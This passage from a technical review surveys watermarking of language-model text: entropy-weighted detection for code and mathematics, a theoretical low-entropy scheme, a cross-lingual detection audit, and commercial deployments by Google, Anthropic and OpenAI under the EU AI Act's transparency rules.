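Both methods require the entropy of the model's prediction at each token. That entropy depends on the prompt, which the detector often doesn't have. A line of code that is almost certain given the problem statement may be hard to predict without it.

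Lu and colleagues tested detection without the true prompt on MBPP programming problems by replacing every prompt with the same generic request for a solution. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged programs that are watermarked. At a false-positive rate below 5%, the plain count had an F1 of 0.498. EWD scored 0.830 with the true prompt and 0.600 with the generic one, while SWEET's threshold scored 0.765 and 0.580. Without the true prompt, both methods lost about 70% of their advantage over the plain count.

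Classification errors weaken detection badly when few tokens are free. In the one-in-ten example, a text of 1,000 tokens has 100 free tokens and 900 forced ones. If the detector classifies 80% of each kind correctly, it scores 80 free tokens and 180 forced ones. It loses a fifth of the signal, and most of the tokens it scores are still noise.

| Tokens of each kind classified correctly | Text length for an expected z-score of 4 |
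|---|---|
| 100% | 280 tokens |
| 90% | 610 tokens |
| 80% | 1,120 tokens |
| 70% | 1,910 tokens |
| 50% (guessing) | 5,520 tokens |

Guessing which tokens are free requires a longer text than counting every token, which takes 2,760 tokens. Even 90% accuracy more than doubles the length needed with perfect accuracy, because forced tokens are much more common than free ones.

Running the original model also takes a lot of compute, and its owner may not want to share it with whoever runs the detector. A smaller, related model can sometimes be used instead. Lee and colleagues watermarked text from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and computed the entropies with the 7-billion-parameter version, which made little difference to detection. They suggest this worked because both models had the same training data.

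Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, replaced the model with a classifier of 130 million parameters. It converts the preceding text into a list of numbers and predicts only whether the next token's entropy is above a threshold. They trained it on StarCoder's entropies for MBPP's training problems. Depending on the threshold, the classifier was right for 81% to 87% of tokens on MBPP's test problems, but only 67% to 76% on HumanEval, which it was not trained on.

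The results were still close to those with the full model. At a false-positive rate below 5%, the Invisible Entropy detector found 78.7% of the HumanEval programs, with a pass rate of 29.4%. SWEET with the full 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder found 78.9%, with a pass rate of 30.1%. When a 1-billion-parameter StarCoder supplied the entropies instead, SWEET's detection rate dropped to 61.5%.

The classifier's errors may hurt so little partly because the generator uses the classifier too. The generator and detector then make similar mistakes, so the detector checks the parts of the text that carry the watermark. Gu and colleagues found that using the classifier in both stages worked better than using it for detection alone.

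The comparison somewhat favours Invisible Entropy, because SWEET's figures are averages over several thresholds. On MBPP, EWD with the 1-billion-parameter StarCoder detected slightly more programs than Invisible Entropy (56.7% against 53.4%), at a similar pass rate. Invisible Entropy also reduces detection time much less than it reduces the number of parameters. Its detection on HumanEval took 100 seconds, compared with 111 for SWEET and 56 for the plain count.

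### Mixed text and mathematics

A single answer often mixes code with comments, or formulas with explanations, and one threshold may not suit both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CATMARK*, designed a watermark that adapts its threshold as the text goes on. At each step it compares the next-token distribution with those of earlier steps and assigns the step to the most similar group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. Each group has its own threshold, a percentile of the entropies seen in that group so far:

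q = e^(−average entropy of the group)

If a group's average entropy is 0.1, then q is 0.90 and the program watermarks only about the top tenth of the group's tokens. If the average is 1, then q is 0.37 and it watermarks about 63%. Predictable passages therefore get few watermarked tokens, and no one has to tune a threshold for code. The detector cannot reconstruct the groups, so it computes a single threshold for the whole text and weights the remaining tokens by entropy. It needs the original model to calculate that entropy.

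Zhang and colleagues tested it with two 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one specialised in code. For the programming problems, the models also had to comment each line. The third benchmark, MATH-500, has 500 mathematics problems that require step-by-step solutions. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 5%.

| Watermark | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH-500 |
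|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 74.4% / 21.3% | 50.5% / 10.4% | 68.6% / 55.0% |
| SWEET, threshold 0.6 | 81.1% / 67.7% | 50.9% / 65.8% | 70.0% / 96.6% |
| SWEET, threshold 1.2 | 82.3% / 43.9% | 51.5% / 33.4% | 69.4% / 79.8% |
| EWD | 74.6% / 81.7% | 50.5% / 64.4% | 68.6% / 99.0% |
| CATMark | 82.3% / 82.9% | 51.6% / 67.2% | 71.6% / 99.0% |

On mathematics, detection rises from 55% with the green list to 99% with EWD, although the two methods watermark the text in the same way and differ only in how they score it. This gain fits the theory if a minority of tokens holds most of the entropy, as Wang and colleagues measured in mathematical reasoning. Mathematics was also much easier to watermark than code, probably because worked solutions are long and contain a lot of ordinary prose.

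It is less clear how much watermarks lower scores on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for unwatermarked text, so their table only compares watermarks with each other. A score of around 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the gap between 68.6% and 71.6% could easily be chance. SWEET also scored slightly lower with the higher threshold, even though it then changes fewer tokens. The gap of nearly 8 points on HumanEval is more convincing, and it agrees with the damage Lee and colleagues found with StarCoder.

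CATMark's main advantage over the simpler methods is that it combines good detection with good output quality. EWD detects almost as many texts but does not reduce the damage watermarking does to quality. With SWEET, adjusting the threshold to improve one makes the other worse.

### Random scores for low entropy

Another approach is to change the pseudorandom scores. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) treats their design as an optimisation problem. SimplexWater gives each token a score of 0 or 1, while HeavyWater draws scores from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few are far larger than the rest.

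A simplified calculation shows why large, rare scores suit predictable text. The uneven pair from earlier has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. A distortion-free sampler may pick the unlikely token only 1% of the time, so it should do so when that token's score exceeds the other's by the most. If half of all scores are 1 and the rest are 0, the unlikely token often has the higher score, but the sampler can't pick it most of those times. The watermark then raises the mean token score by 0.01. Scores in unmarked text have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the expected z-score reaches 4 after 40,000 tokens.

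Now suppose that only about 1% of scores are 1. The unlikely token then has the higher score about 1% of the time, which is as often as the sampler may pick it. The gain is still 0.01, but the standard deviation is only 0.1, so 1,600 tokens are enough. Rare scores are worse for the even pair, which needs 1,600 tokens with them but only 64 with the common scores. The best scores therefore depend on how predictable the text is.

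Such a detector needs only the key and the text, because it never has to estimate entropy.

### A guarantee at one bit per token

Theorists have studied how little entropy a watermark needs to be both undetectable without the key and hard to remove. The undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues works at low entropy but needs a long, unedited passage. Later schemes survive scattered edits, but the entropy they need per token grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size and is far more than code has.

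Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), removed the dependence on vocabulary size. Their theorem requires only that, in some sufficiently long stretch of the output, a constant fraction δ of the tokens have a surprisal of at least 1 bit (a probability of at most one half).

The construction starts from a pseudorandom code, a string of bits that looks random without the key but that a key holder can recognise even after many of the bits have changed. A secret function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the program draws two candidate tokens, as in a match of SynthID-Text's tournament, and keeps the one whose bit matches the next bit of the code, choosing at random if both or neither match. Because the code looks random, the model's probabilities look unchanged to anyone without the key.

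A token with at least 1 bit of surprisal comes from a pair of different candidates at least half the time, and two different candidates have different bits half the time. The program can therefore choose the right bit at least a quarter of the time, and it is right by chance in half of the remaining cases. Overall, such a token matches the code with a probability of at least

1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8

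Other tokens match at least half the time, so the expected share of wrong bits is at most 1/2 − δ/8, where δ is the share of tokens with enough surprisal. If one token in ten has enough, this limit is 48.75%. The watermark's code therefore has to be recognisable even when almost half of its bits are wrong.

Which edits the watermark survives depends on what one is willing to assume:

| Edits it survives | Assumption |
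|---|---|
| Random replacement of any fraction of tokens below one half | Learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms |
| The same, plus random deletion of any fraction below 100% | The same, and the watermark's bit errors are independent and equally likely at every token |
| Any insertions and deletions, up to a small constant fraction | The "permuted codes" conjecture, and enough surprising tokens across the whole output |

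LPN is the problem of recovering secret bits when given only whether many sums of those bits are odd or even, with some of the answers wrong. In the first two rows, an attacker can choose a replacement for each token in advance, such as a synonym, but the tokens that change are selected at random. In the last row, the attacker can choose the edits freely, but the fraction of the text that can be edited with the watermark still guaranteed to survive is roughly proportional to the fourth power of δ, so halving the share of surprising tokens would make that fraction about 16 times smaller.

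No watermark design can withstand an attacker who can change half the words in a text made up of fair choices between "zero" and "one". Such an attacker can turn the text into any of about half of all possible texts, so a detector that still flagged whatever the attacker produced would also flag a large share of unrelated texts.

The theorem describes what happens as texts and keys grow, and it gives little information about a short program. Suppose one token in ten is a fair choice between two options and the rest are certain. Even a detector that already knew the code would need about 25,600 tokens for a z-score of 4, because it counts every token. The theorem's advantage over the entropy-based methods is that the detector needs no access to the model or the prompt.

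| Method | What the detector needs besides the text and the key |
|---|---|
| Plain green-list count | Nothing |
| SWEET | The original model or a close relative, the threshold, and ideally the prompt |
| EWD | The original model or a close relative, and ideally the prompt |
| Invisible Entropy | A small classifier trained on the original model's entropies |
| CATMark | The original model |
| HeavyWater, SimplexWater | Nothing |
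| Mazor and colleagues | The secret functions that assign bits to tokens |

### Rewriting existing code and prose

A language model can also add a watermark to finished text by rewriting it. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) tested this on code and prose in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* For code, they had Llama models rewrite solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems. The Gumbel sampler gave the best balance between keeping programs working and making the watermark detectable, ahead of SynthID-Text, the green list and SWEET. The table shows the Gumbel sampler's results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

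| Llama model and temperature | Programs that still work | Detected, all programs | Detected, working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1.4 | 16% | 72% | 29% |
| 8B, 1.0 | 92% | 4% | 3% |
| 8B, 1.2 | 89% | 12% | 11% |
| 8B, 1.4 | 71% | 41% | 29% |
| 70B, 1.4 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows that a detection rate can be misleading on its own. Broken programs often end in repetitive text, which inflates the rate, so the figures for working programs are more reliable. The largest model was the worst choice for watermarking. At almost the same share of working programs, the detection rate was 11% for the 8B model and 0% for the 70B model, because the larger model's output has less entropy.

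The watermark was much easier to detect in prose. When the 8B model rewrote English Wikipedia articles at temperature 1, the median p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score as high, was about 1 in 6,500. For working programs it was 0.18, which is no evidence of a watermark. But the Wikipedia texts had 400 to 600 tokens, while the original programs averaged about 95. If z-scores grow with the square root of length, the median p-value for Wikipedia texts as short as the programs would be around 0.06. By this rough estimate, code needs about three times as many tokens as prose for the same z-score, at both temperature 1.0 and 1.2, and the rest of the gap comes from the programs being short.

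Scoring only high-entropy tokens helped a lot with code and mathematics but did little for rewritten prose. On passages from Dickens, Fernandez and colleagues found that many settings hardly benefited from any entropy threshold, and that the typical improvement never exceeded 20%. Prose has fewer forced tokens to skip. The detector also had to estimate entropy without the original passage, which the model had as input when rewriting, so the estimates were probably wrong for many tokens.

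## Watermark detection across languages

Researchers test most text watermarks on English. One might expect different results in other languages because a model may have more or less choice when writing them, and because higher fertility (more tokens per word) spreads a sentence's entropy over more tokens. Experiments find large differences, but the languages where detection works poorly vary with the watermark, the model and the prompts.

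### An audit of eleven languages

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, covering English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. It used texts from the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models: Mistral NeMo 12B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B.

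The base models continued translations of the same sentences, so the prompts had the same content in every language. The tuned models answered prompts written by native speakers, which are closer to real use but differ between languages. For every combination of language, watermark and model version, the researchers generated 500 pairs of one watermarked and one unwatermarked text. Each text had 100 to 200 tokens, sampled at temperature 0.7.

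The tests covered six watermarks. KGW is the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Unigram keeps one green list for the whole text instead of drawing a new one at every token. XSIR builds its lists from groups of words with similar meanings in different languages, to help the watermark survive translation. DIP reweights the tokens using a keyed shuffle of the vocabulary, and the changes average out over many keys. SynthID-Text uses tournament sampling, and EXPEdit is a form of keyed sampling.

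Nemecek and colleagues set each detection threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. They did this once with a single threshold for all languages and once with a separate threshold for each language. The table shows their results averaged over the three models and eleven languages.

| Watermark | Base, shared threshold | Base, separate thresholds | Tuned, shared threshold | Tuned, separate thresholds | AUC, tuned |
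|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 98% | 98% | 57% | 59% | 0.94 |
| Unigram | 59% | 91% | 30% | 41% | 0.90 |
| XSIR | 59% | 82% | 13% | 24% | 0.83 |
| DIP | 96% | 96% | 39% | 40% | 0.89 |
| SynthID-Text | over 99% | over 99% | 82% | 81% | 0.98 |
| EXPEdit | over 99% | over 99% | 43% | 45% | 0.79 |

### Misplaced thresholds and missing signals

A detector can miss watermarked texts because their signal is weak, or because the threshold is too high even for a clear signal. AUC helps distinguish these two causes because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

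Unigram on the base version of Gemma is the clearest case of a misplaced threshold. With the shared threshold, the detector found none of the watermarked texts in any language, yet the average AUC was 0.986. The threshold was a z-score of 14.14, or √200. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens that are all green scores √T, so 14.14 is the highest score a 200-token text can reach. At least 1% of the unwatermarked texts must have scored that high, probably because the model got stuck repeating a few tokens that happened to be green.

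Many of these texts were not in the language of the prompt. When Nemecek and colleagues kept only texts in the right language, the threshold dropped to 4.53 and the detection rate rose from zero to 98.7%. Allowing 5% false positives instead of 1% had almost the same effect. Using a separate threshold for each language raised the detection rate to 96% or more in nine languages but left it at zero in Hindi and Vietnamese.

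XSIR has a different problem on the base version of Qwen. Its average detection rate was 21.5% with the shared threshold, and removing texts in the wrong language didn't help. The rate was 82% for Hindi but 17% for English. Separate thresholds raised the average to 79.4%, although the rate for Hindi fell to about 53%.

Hindi's own threshold must therefore be higher than the shared one, so the shared threshold flags more than 1% of unwatermarked Hindi texts. If the overall false-positive rate is 1% across eleven equally large groups, the rate in one of them could be as high as 11%. A shared threshold can thus miss more watermarked texts in some languages and wrongly flag more unwatermarked texts in others.

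Setting a separate threshold for each language requires many unwatermarked texts in each one. With 500 such texts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the five highest-scoring texts determine the threshold. The true rate could then fall anywhere between roughly 0.3% and 2% by chance.

### The fall after instruction tuning

With a shared threshold, the average detection rate across all watermarks and models fell from 85% for the base models to 44% for the tuned ones. Only SynthID-Text on Mistral and Qwen stayed above 90%. Nemecek and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to calibration, because AUC stayed above 0.5 in 197 of 198 combinations of watermark, model and language.

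Their own results don't support this. The signal itself had become much weaker, and separate thresholds raised the average for tuned models only from 44% to 48%. An AUC above 0.5 also means only that the detector does better than chance. If watermarked and unwatermarked scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.90 puts their averages 1.81 standard deviations apart. A threshold with 1% false positives lies 2.33 standard deviations above the unwatermarked average, so even if it were placed perfectly, it would detect only about 30% of the watermarked texts.

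Nemecek and colleagues say that the tuned models' output had higher entropy and that this pushed the two sets of scores closer together. In theory, higher entropy should push them apart, because the expected scores of watermarked text rise with entropy in all three main designs. Instruction tuning also usually lowers entropy.

The audit's measurements of text quality also suggest lower entropy. One of them, MAUVE, scores the similarity of two collections of texts from 0 (completely different) to 1 (practically identical). For SynthID-Text on Gemma, MAUVE between watermarked and unwatermarked texts rose from 0.095 in the base version to 0.994 in the tuned version, while detection fell from 100% to 60%. Nemecek and colleagues note that weak detection went with little change to the text. Both would be expected if the tuned model was nearly certain of most tokens, because the watermark could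 then rarely affect the choice.

The tuned models' shorter outputs explain little of the fall. They averaged 168 to 180 tokens, compared with 187 to 197 for the base models, a difference that would lower a z-score by only 2% to 8%. Lower entropy is therefore the better explanation, although the audit did not measure the entropy of the models' next-token distributions.

Detection can still work well on tuned models. Park and colleagues tested KGW on tuned models in six languages, and the detector found 99.5% of the watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. The audit's average for KGW on tuned models was 76% at the same false-positive rate. Park and colleagues used smaller models and had them continue encyclopedia and news articles, which probably leaves more choice of words than answering a request does.

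### Language families

The audit also asks whether related languages have similar detection rates. It measures inequality between languages as

G = ½ × (standard deviation / mean)²

This quantity is exactly the sum of two parts, one from differences between language families and one from differences within them. Where detection rates differed noticeably, differences between families accounted for an average of 89.4% of the total for base models and 88.1% for tuned models.

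These shares are less striking than they look, because six of the eight families contain only one language and so cannot have any variation within them. The other two are Germanic (English and Dutch) and Romance (French, Spanish and Portuguese). If languages were assigned at random to families of these sizes, the expected share between families would be 70%. Nemecek and colleagues compared their results with all 4,620 possible assignments and found that chance would rarely produce shares this high (p = 0.009 for base models and 0.033 for tuned ones, after correcting for multiple tests).

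The evidence for a family effect is thus real but limited. It depends on similarities between the two Germanic languages and among the three Romance languages, and each of the other families is represented by a single language. In a comparison of only the Germanic and Romance languages, the typical share between the two families was 24.4% for tuned models, about what chance would give.

For tuned models, a Romance language was among the two languages with the lowest detection rates in 14 of the 18 combinations of watermark and model. Two languages picked at random would include a Romance language about half the time. Chinese was never in the bottom two, and Arabic was there only once. The order was different for base models. With Mistral, Chinese was in the bottom two for five of the six watermarks, though its detection rate was above 93% for four of them.

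### What predicts the differences

Nemecek and colleagues tested several possible causes, one at a time. The table shows how much of the variation in the base models' detection rates each one explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Language adherence is the share of unwatermarked texts that a model writes in the language of the prompt.

| Watermark | Language adherence | Fertility | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
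| KGW | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Unigram | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| XSIR | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DIP | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EXPEdit | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 |

Detection rates depend partly on whether the model writes in the right language. The base version of Qwen kept to Turkish in only 57% of its unwatermarked texts, and Turkish had its lowest detection rates for both KGW (88%) and DIP (80%). Counting only texts in the right language raised the lowest rate for any language to 96% for KGW and 85% for DIP.

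Fertility predicts detection well for EXPEdit and weakly for DIP. That fits the theory, because higher fertility leaves less choice per token. But the differences it explains are small, because EXPEdit's detection rate was at least 94.6% in every language. For SynthID-Text, the rates differed by at most one percentage point between languages.

The audit measured surprisal by scoring the finished texts with a separate model, XGLM 7.5B. Those values can differ a lot from the entropy of the distributions that Mistral, Gemma or Qwen sampled from, so entropy may still matter even though surprisal explains little.

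None of these causes explains the much larger differences between languages after instruction tuning. The only clear relationship in the instruction-tuned models was between adherence and detection for XSIR, at 0.29. A larger model did not remove the differences either. When Qwen2.5 7B was replaced with the 72B version, which has the same tokenizer, average detection fell from 96.5% to 93.6% for KGW and from 21.5% to 17.5% for XSIR, and stayed at 99.7% for SynthID-Text.

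Fertility is a better predictor of damage to the text. It explains 39% of the variation in MAUVE for KGW on base models and 35% on tuned models. A sentence that takes more tokens gives the watermark more opportunities to change it.

In the audit, SynthID-Text and EXPEdit surprisingly changed the base models' texts far more than the green lists did, although both should preserve each token's probability on average over keys. Park and colleagues found the reverse on tuned models, where SynthID-Text shifted the median perplexity of the output by 0.46 and KGW by 1.29. The damage to quality evidently depends on the implementation and the setting, so the audit's ranking may not hold elsewhere.

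### Conflicting explanations from smaller studies

Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal, their watermark based on the Gumbel sampler, on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model answered 2,000 questions in English and 1,000 in each of four other languages. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To correct roughly for length, the last column gives the median p-value converted to a z-score and divided by the square root of the average answer length.

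| Language | Detected | Tokens per answer | z-score / √tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 83.3% | 161 | 0.35 |
| Chinese | 79.5% | 144 | 0.34 |
| Hindi | 59.0% | 166 | 0.27 |
| English | 53.6% | 124 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 51.0% | 181 | 0.23 |

English moves ahead of Hindi after the correction, but Japanese remains last even though its answers are the longest. The model's reasoning also carried the watermark, and adding those tokens to the length leaves English third, Hindi fourth and Japanese last.

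Sander and colleagues think Arabic and Chinese do well because they have more entropy per token. They attribute the result for Japanese to a more constrained vocabulary and lower entropy in Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts. These explanations conflict, because Chinese cannot have both unusually high and unusually low entropy per token. The researchers also don't report entropy for any of the languages, and the English questions came from a different dataset from the others.

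Watermarks can be easy to detect in Japanese text. Using the Gumbel detector at a false-positive rate of 5%, Park and colleagues detected practically every watermarked Japanese text, compared with about 95% of the English ones. The Japanese texts came from Sarashina2.2 3B, a model made for Japanese, and the English ones from Llama 3.2 1B, so the model may matter more than the language.

In *MirrorMark*, Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026) found that detection thresholds do not transfer well between some languages. Their watermark also carries a short message, split into symbols. Each possible symbol value reflects the pseudorandom numbers differently. The multilingual test used 12 symbols with eight possible values each. For each symbol, the detector tries all eight reflections and keeps the one that fits best.

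Gemma 7B generated 500 pairs of 200-token news articles in English, Chinese and Russian. A detection threshold set on English flagged too many unwatermarked Chinese texts but worked about as well for Russian as for English. A threshold set on Chinese was too strict for the other two languages. The watermark was reliably detectable in all three languages with suitable thresholds.

Jiang and colleagues say this is because Chinese has lower next-token entropy than English and Russian. They cite a study by Montemurro and Zanette, but it supports the claim only weakly. The study's entropy estimate for Chinese was only slightly below its estimate for English, and both are for words in human texts, not language model tokens. The study covered eight languages, but not Russian.

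Low entropy also shouldn't directly raise the scores of unwatermarked text, because those scores depend only on the pseudorandom numbers. But it could raise them indirectly by making the text more repetitive. With fewer different numbers behind each symbol, the best of the eight reflections is more likely to score highly by luck. In one test in the same study, this effect was so strong that a threshold set on 400-token texts flagged 83% of unwatermarked 200-token texts. Repetition in the Chinese texts could therefore explain the shift, but the study did not measure it.

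In a study of rewriting existing text, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues found a worse balance between quality and detection in Spanish, French and Russian than in English. The Spanish and French results fit the audit's low detection rates for Romance languages, but in the MirrorMark experiment, results for Russian were much like those for English. Without entropy measurements for each model and language, there is no good reason to call any of these languages inherently difficult to watermark.

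### Using grammar to find the choices

Entropy-based detectors such as SWEET and EWD need a language model to estimate how much choice there was at each token. *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from grammar instead. Its watermark, STELA, uses the measure of grammatical choice described earlier, λ. A table made from human texts gives λ for each sequence of parts of speech, from 0 (no choice) to 1 (all options equally likely).

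STELA is a green-list watermark with a bias of δ × λ, so it is stronger where grammar allows more continuations. The detector weights each token by λ, using the same formula as EWD. It needs the key, the tokenizer, the table and a part-of-speech tagger, but no language model.

The average λ over all contexts was 0.575 for English, 0.523 for Chinese and 0.475 for Korean. STELA divides the usual bias of 2 by this average, so its strongest possible bias ranges from 3.5 in English to 4.2 in Korean. These averages are weak evidence of which language is freer, because they depend on the labels. With a simpler set of labels shared by all languages, the Korean average rose to 0.647, slightly above the Chinese average of 0.643. Detailed labels distinguish the Korean particles that mark subjects and objects, which makes more positions look predictable.

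The table below averages the detection rates over three small models, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Watermark | English stories | Chinese news | Korean web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 96.2% | 96.1% | 91.9% |
| SWEET | 92.7% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| EWD | 93.9% | 90.0% | 92.1% |
| STELA | 96.8% | 96.8% | 95.3% |

STELA's advantage over a plain green list is largest in Korean, where its detection rate is 3.4 percentage points higher. In English and Chinese, the difference is less than one point. Each language had a different task, so the table is better for comparing watermarks than for comparing languages.

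LUNA, the later design by Park and colleagues, applies the same idea to SynthID-Text's tournament. It uses 5 layers in contexts where grammar leaves little choice, 15 in the middle half of contexts and 30 where grammar leaves the most choice. LUNA sets the number of layers before it picks each token, so it keeps the tournament's guarantee for single tokens.

In tests on English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic, LUNA had an average AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.997 for SynthID-Text. It shifted median perplexity by 0.045, about a tenth of SynthID-Text's 0.46. Part of this gain probably comes from using fewer layers, since LUNA's settings imply an average of about 16, while the SynthID-Text baseline had 28 at almost every token. Park and colleagues also chose the length of the grammatical context that gave the smallest shift for each language and type of text. With one length throughout,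 the shift was between 0.10 and 0.14, still smaller than for any other watermark they tested.

They also built a version that set the number of layers by the model's entropy instead of grammar. Its AUC was within 0.0001 of LUNA's, and it changed the text somewhat more on four of five quality measures. Grammar can therefore replace the model's entropy in this setting. The comparison is a weak test of which signal finds the choices better, though, because detection was already close to perfect for nearly all the watermarks.

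The part of speech of the next word is often predictable when the word itself is not. Park and colleagues illustrate LUNA with translations of the sentence "She quickly opened the old book." In English, "book" gets only 5 layers, because a noun is very likely after "the old". In Korean, the word for "book" gets 30. But thousands of nouns could follow "the old", so a language model may have plenty of choice where LUNA applies its weakest watermark.

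The grammatical signal in STELA has the same limitation. In 500 English texts, the correlation between average λ and average token entropy was 0.351, so λ accounts for about 12% of the variation in average entropy. In English, content words such as nouns and verbs contributed 43% of STELA's detection score, about the same as function words such as "the" and "of". Content words contributed 67% in Chinese and 74% in Korean. These shares also depend on how often each kind of word occurs, so they don't show that a single Korean noun offers more choice than an English one.

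## Text watermarks in public use

The experiments described so far used research code on open models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark text in commercial products. None of them has published its full production settings, so outsiders can test the methods but not the products.

### Google's live trial

Google has used SynthID-Text, the tournament watermark, in Gemini since 2024. The paper that introduced it, by Dathathri and colleagues, reported a live comparison covering nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google served a watermarked model to part of its traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. The difference was not statistically significant, according to the summary in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side also saw no difference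 in quality.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran the trial itself, published only aggregate results and used the distortion-free version, which is designed to preserve the quality of a single response. Aggregate results could hide a loss of quality in one kind of text, such as code. The trial measured only quality, so it provides no evidence of how often a detector would find the watermark.

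### The EU's 200-token threshold

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, is a voluntary way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

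According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts anything shorter. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, describes the same threshold but says shorter texts also need a watermark, though it doesn't have to be as reliable.

Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so the watermark is its only required mark. Text in a file format that supports metadata ("containerised" text) also needs digitally signed metadata. The metadata doesn't depend on entropy, so it works equally well for a table of figures and a short story, as long as nobody strips it out. Freshfields mentions no separate threshold for source code, and Nemecek and colleagues write that code falls under the same detectability obligation as other text.

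A text's token count is a poor measure of how strong its watermark can be. In the earlier green-list example, with half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, a 200-token text has an expected z-score of 10.8 if every token is free but only 1.1 if one in ten is. The table also shows the cases in between and the share of watermarked texts a detector would flag.

| Free tokens in a 200-token text | Expected z-score | Flagged at z = 4 | Flagged at 1% false positives |
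|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.8 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 5.4 | 95% | over 99% |
| 3 in 10 | 3.2 | 19% | 84% |
| 1 in 5 | 2.2 | 2% | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 10% |

These figures illustrate the theory and do not estimate the performance of any commercial detector. But they show that two texts of the same length, 200 tokens, can be at opposite ends of the scale.

The threshold also corresponds to different amounts of text in different languages. At the rates Hryszko reported for Qwen2.5's tokenizer, 200 tokens are about 900 characters of English or 570 of Polish. In the earlier example of a sentence with 40 bits of entropy, 200 tokens would hold ten English sentences, with 400 bits, but only five Hindi sentences, with 200 bits. Even within one language, a new tokenizer can make a text reach the threshold. With the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced in Claude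 Opus 4.7, a 150-token passage could grow to about 200 tokens without containing any more choices of wording.

### Anthropic's account of predictable text

Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 watermark their text worldwide, and users cannot turn this off. Anthropic has since added watermarks to the output of many older models. It uses its own version of SynthID-Text and is fairly open about where it works badly.

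The watermark is sparse in factual passages because they leave the model few choices of words. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect the choice. Short texts also contain too few choices for reliable detection, and confidence in the result grows with the length of the text.

Proofreading is a more extreme case, because a person wrote nearly all the words. Anthropic warns that a handful of corrections might be too few to detect. Suppose Claude changes 30 tokens in an essay of 1,000, and each change is a free choice. With the green-list settings above, the expected z-score is only 0.7. Those 30 tokens would score 4.2 if tested alone, but the detector can't identify which tokens Claude changed.

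A translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. But the original fixes the meaning, so a translation probably has less entropy than a text that Claude composes freely. Anthropic gives no detection rates for either.

Anthropic says the watermark "isn't applied" in code where an exact output is required, and that code generally has less of it than other text. Comments and arbitrary choices of terms can still carry it. This wording could mean that the software switches the watermark off below some entropy threshold, as SWEET does, or that the watermark has no effect on a forced token. Nemecek and colleagues note that no provider discloses whether it uses such a threshold, or how much of its output would fall below one.

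Anthropic also describes the watermark as choosing between equally good words, but a sampler selects tokens using only their probabilities, not their quality. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 5%, a distortion-free watermark will still pick it 5% of the time, averaged over keys. This is the same rate as without the watermark.

Text from six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The help page gives no reason. Settings that reduce entropy would weaken the watermark, but a software limitation could also be responsible.

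As of early December 2026, Claude's detector was in private preview. Anthropic offers it to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. This limited access is consistent with the Code. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code restricts less reliable tools, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists.

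### OpenAI's entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the company planned to add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks and let API customers anywhere switch it on. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

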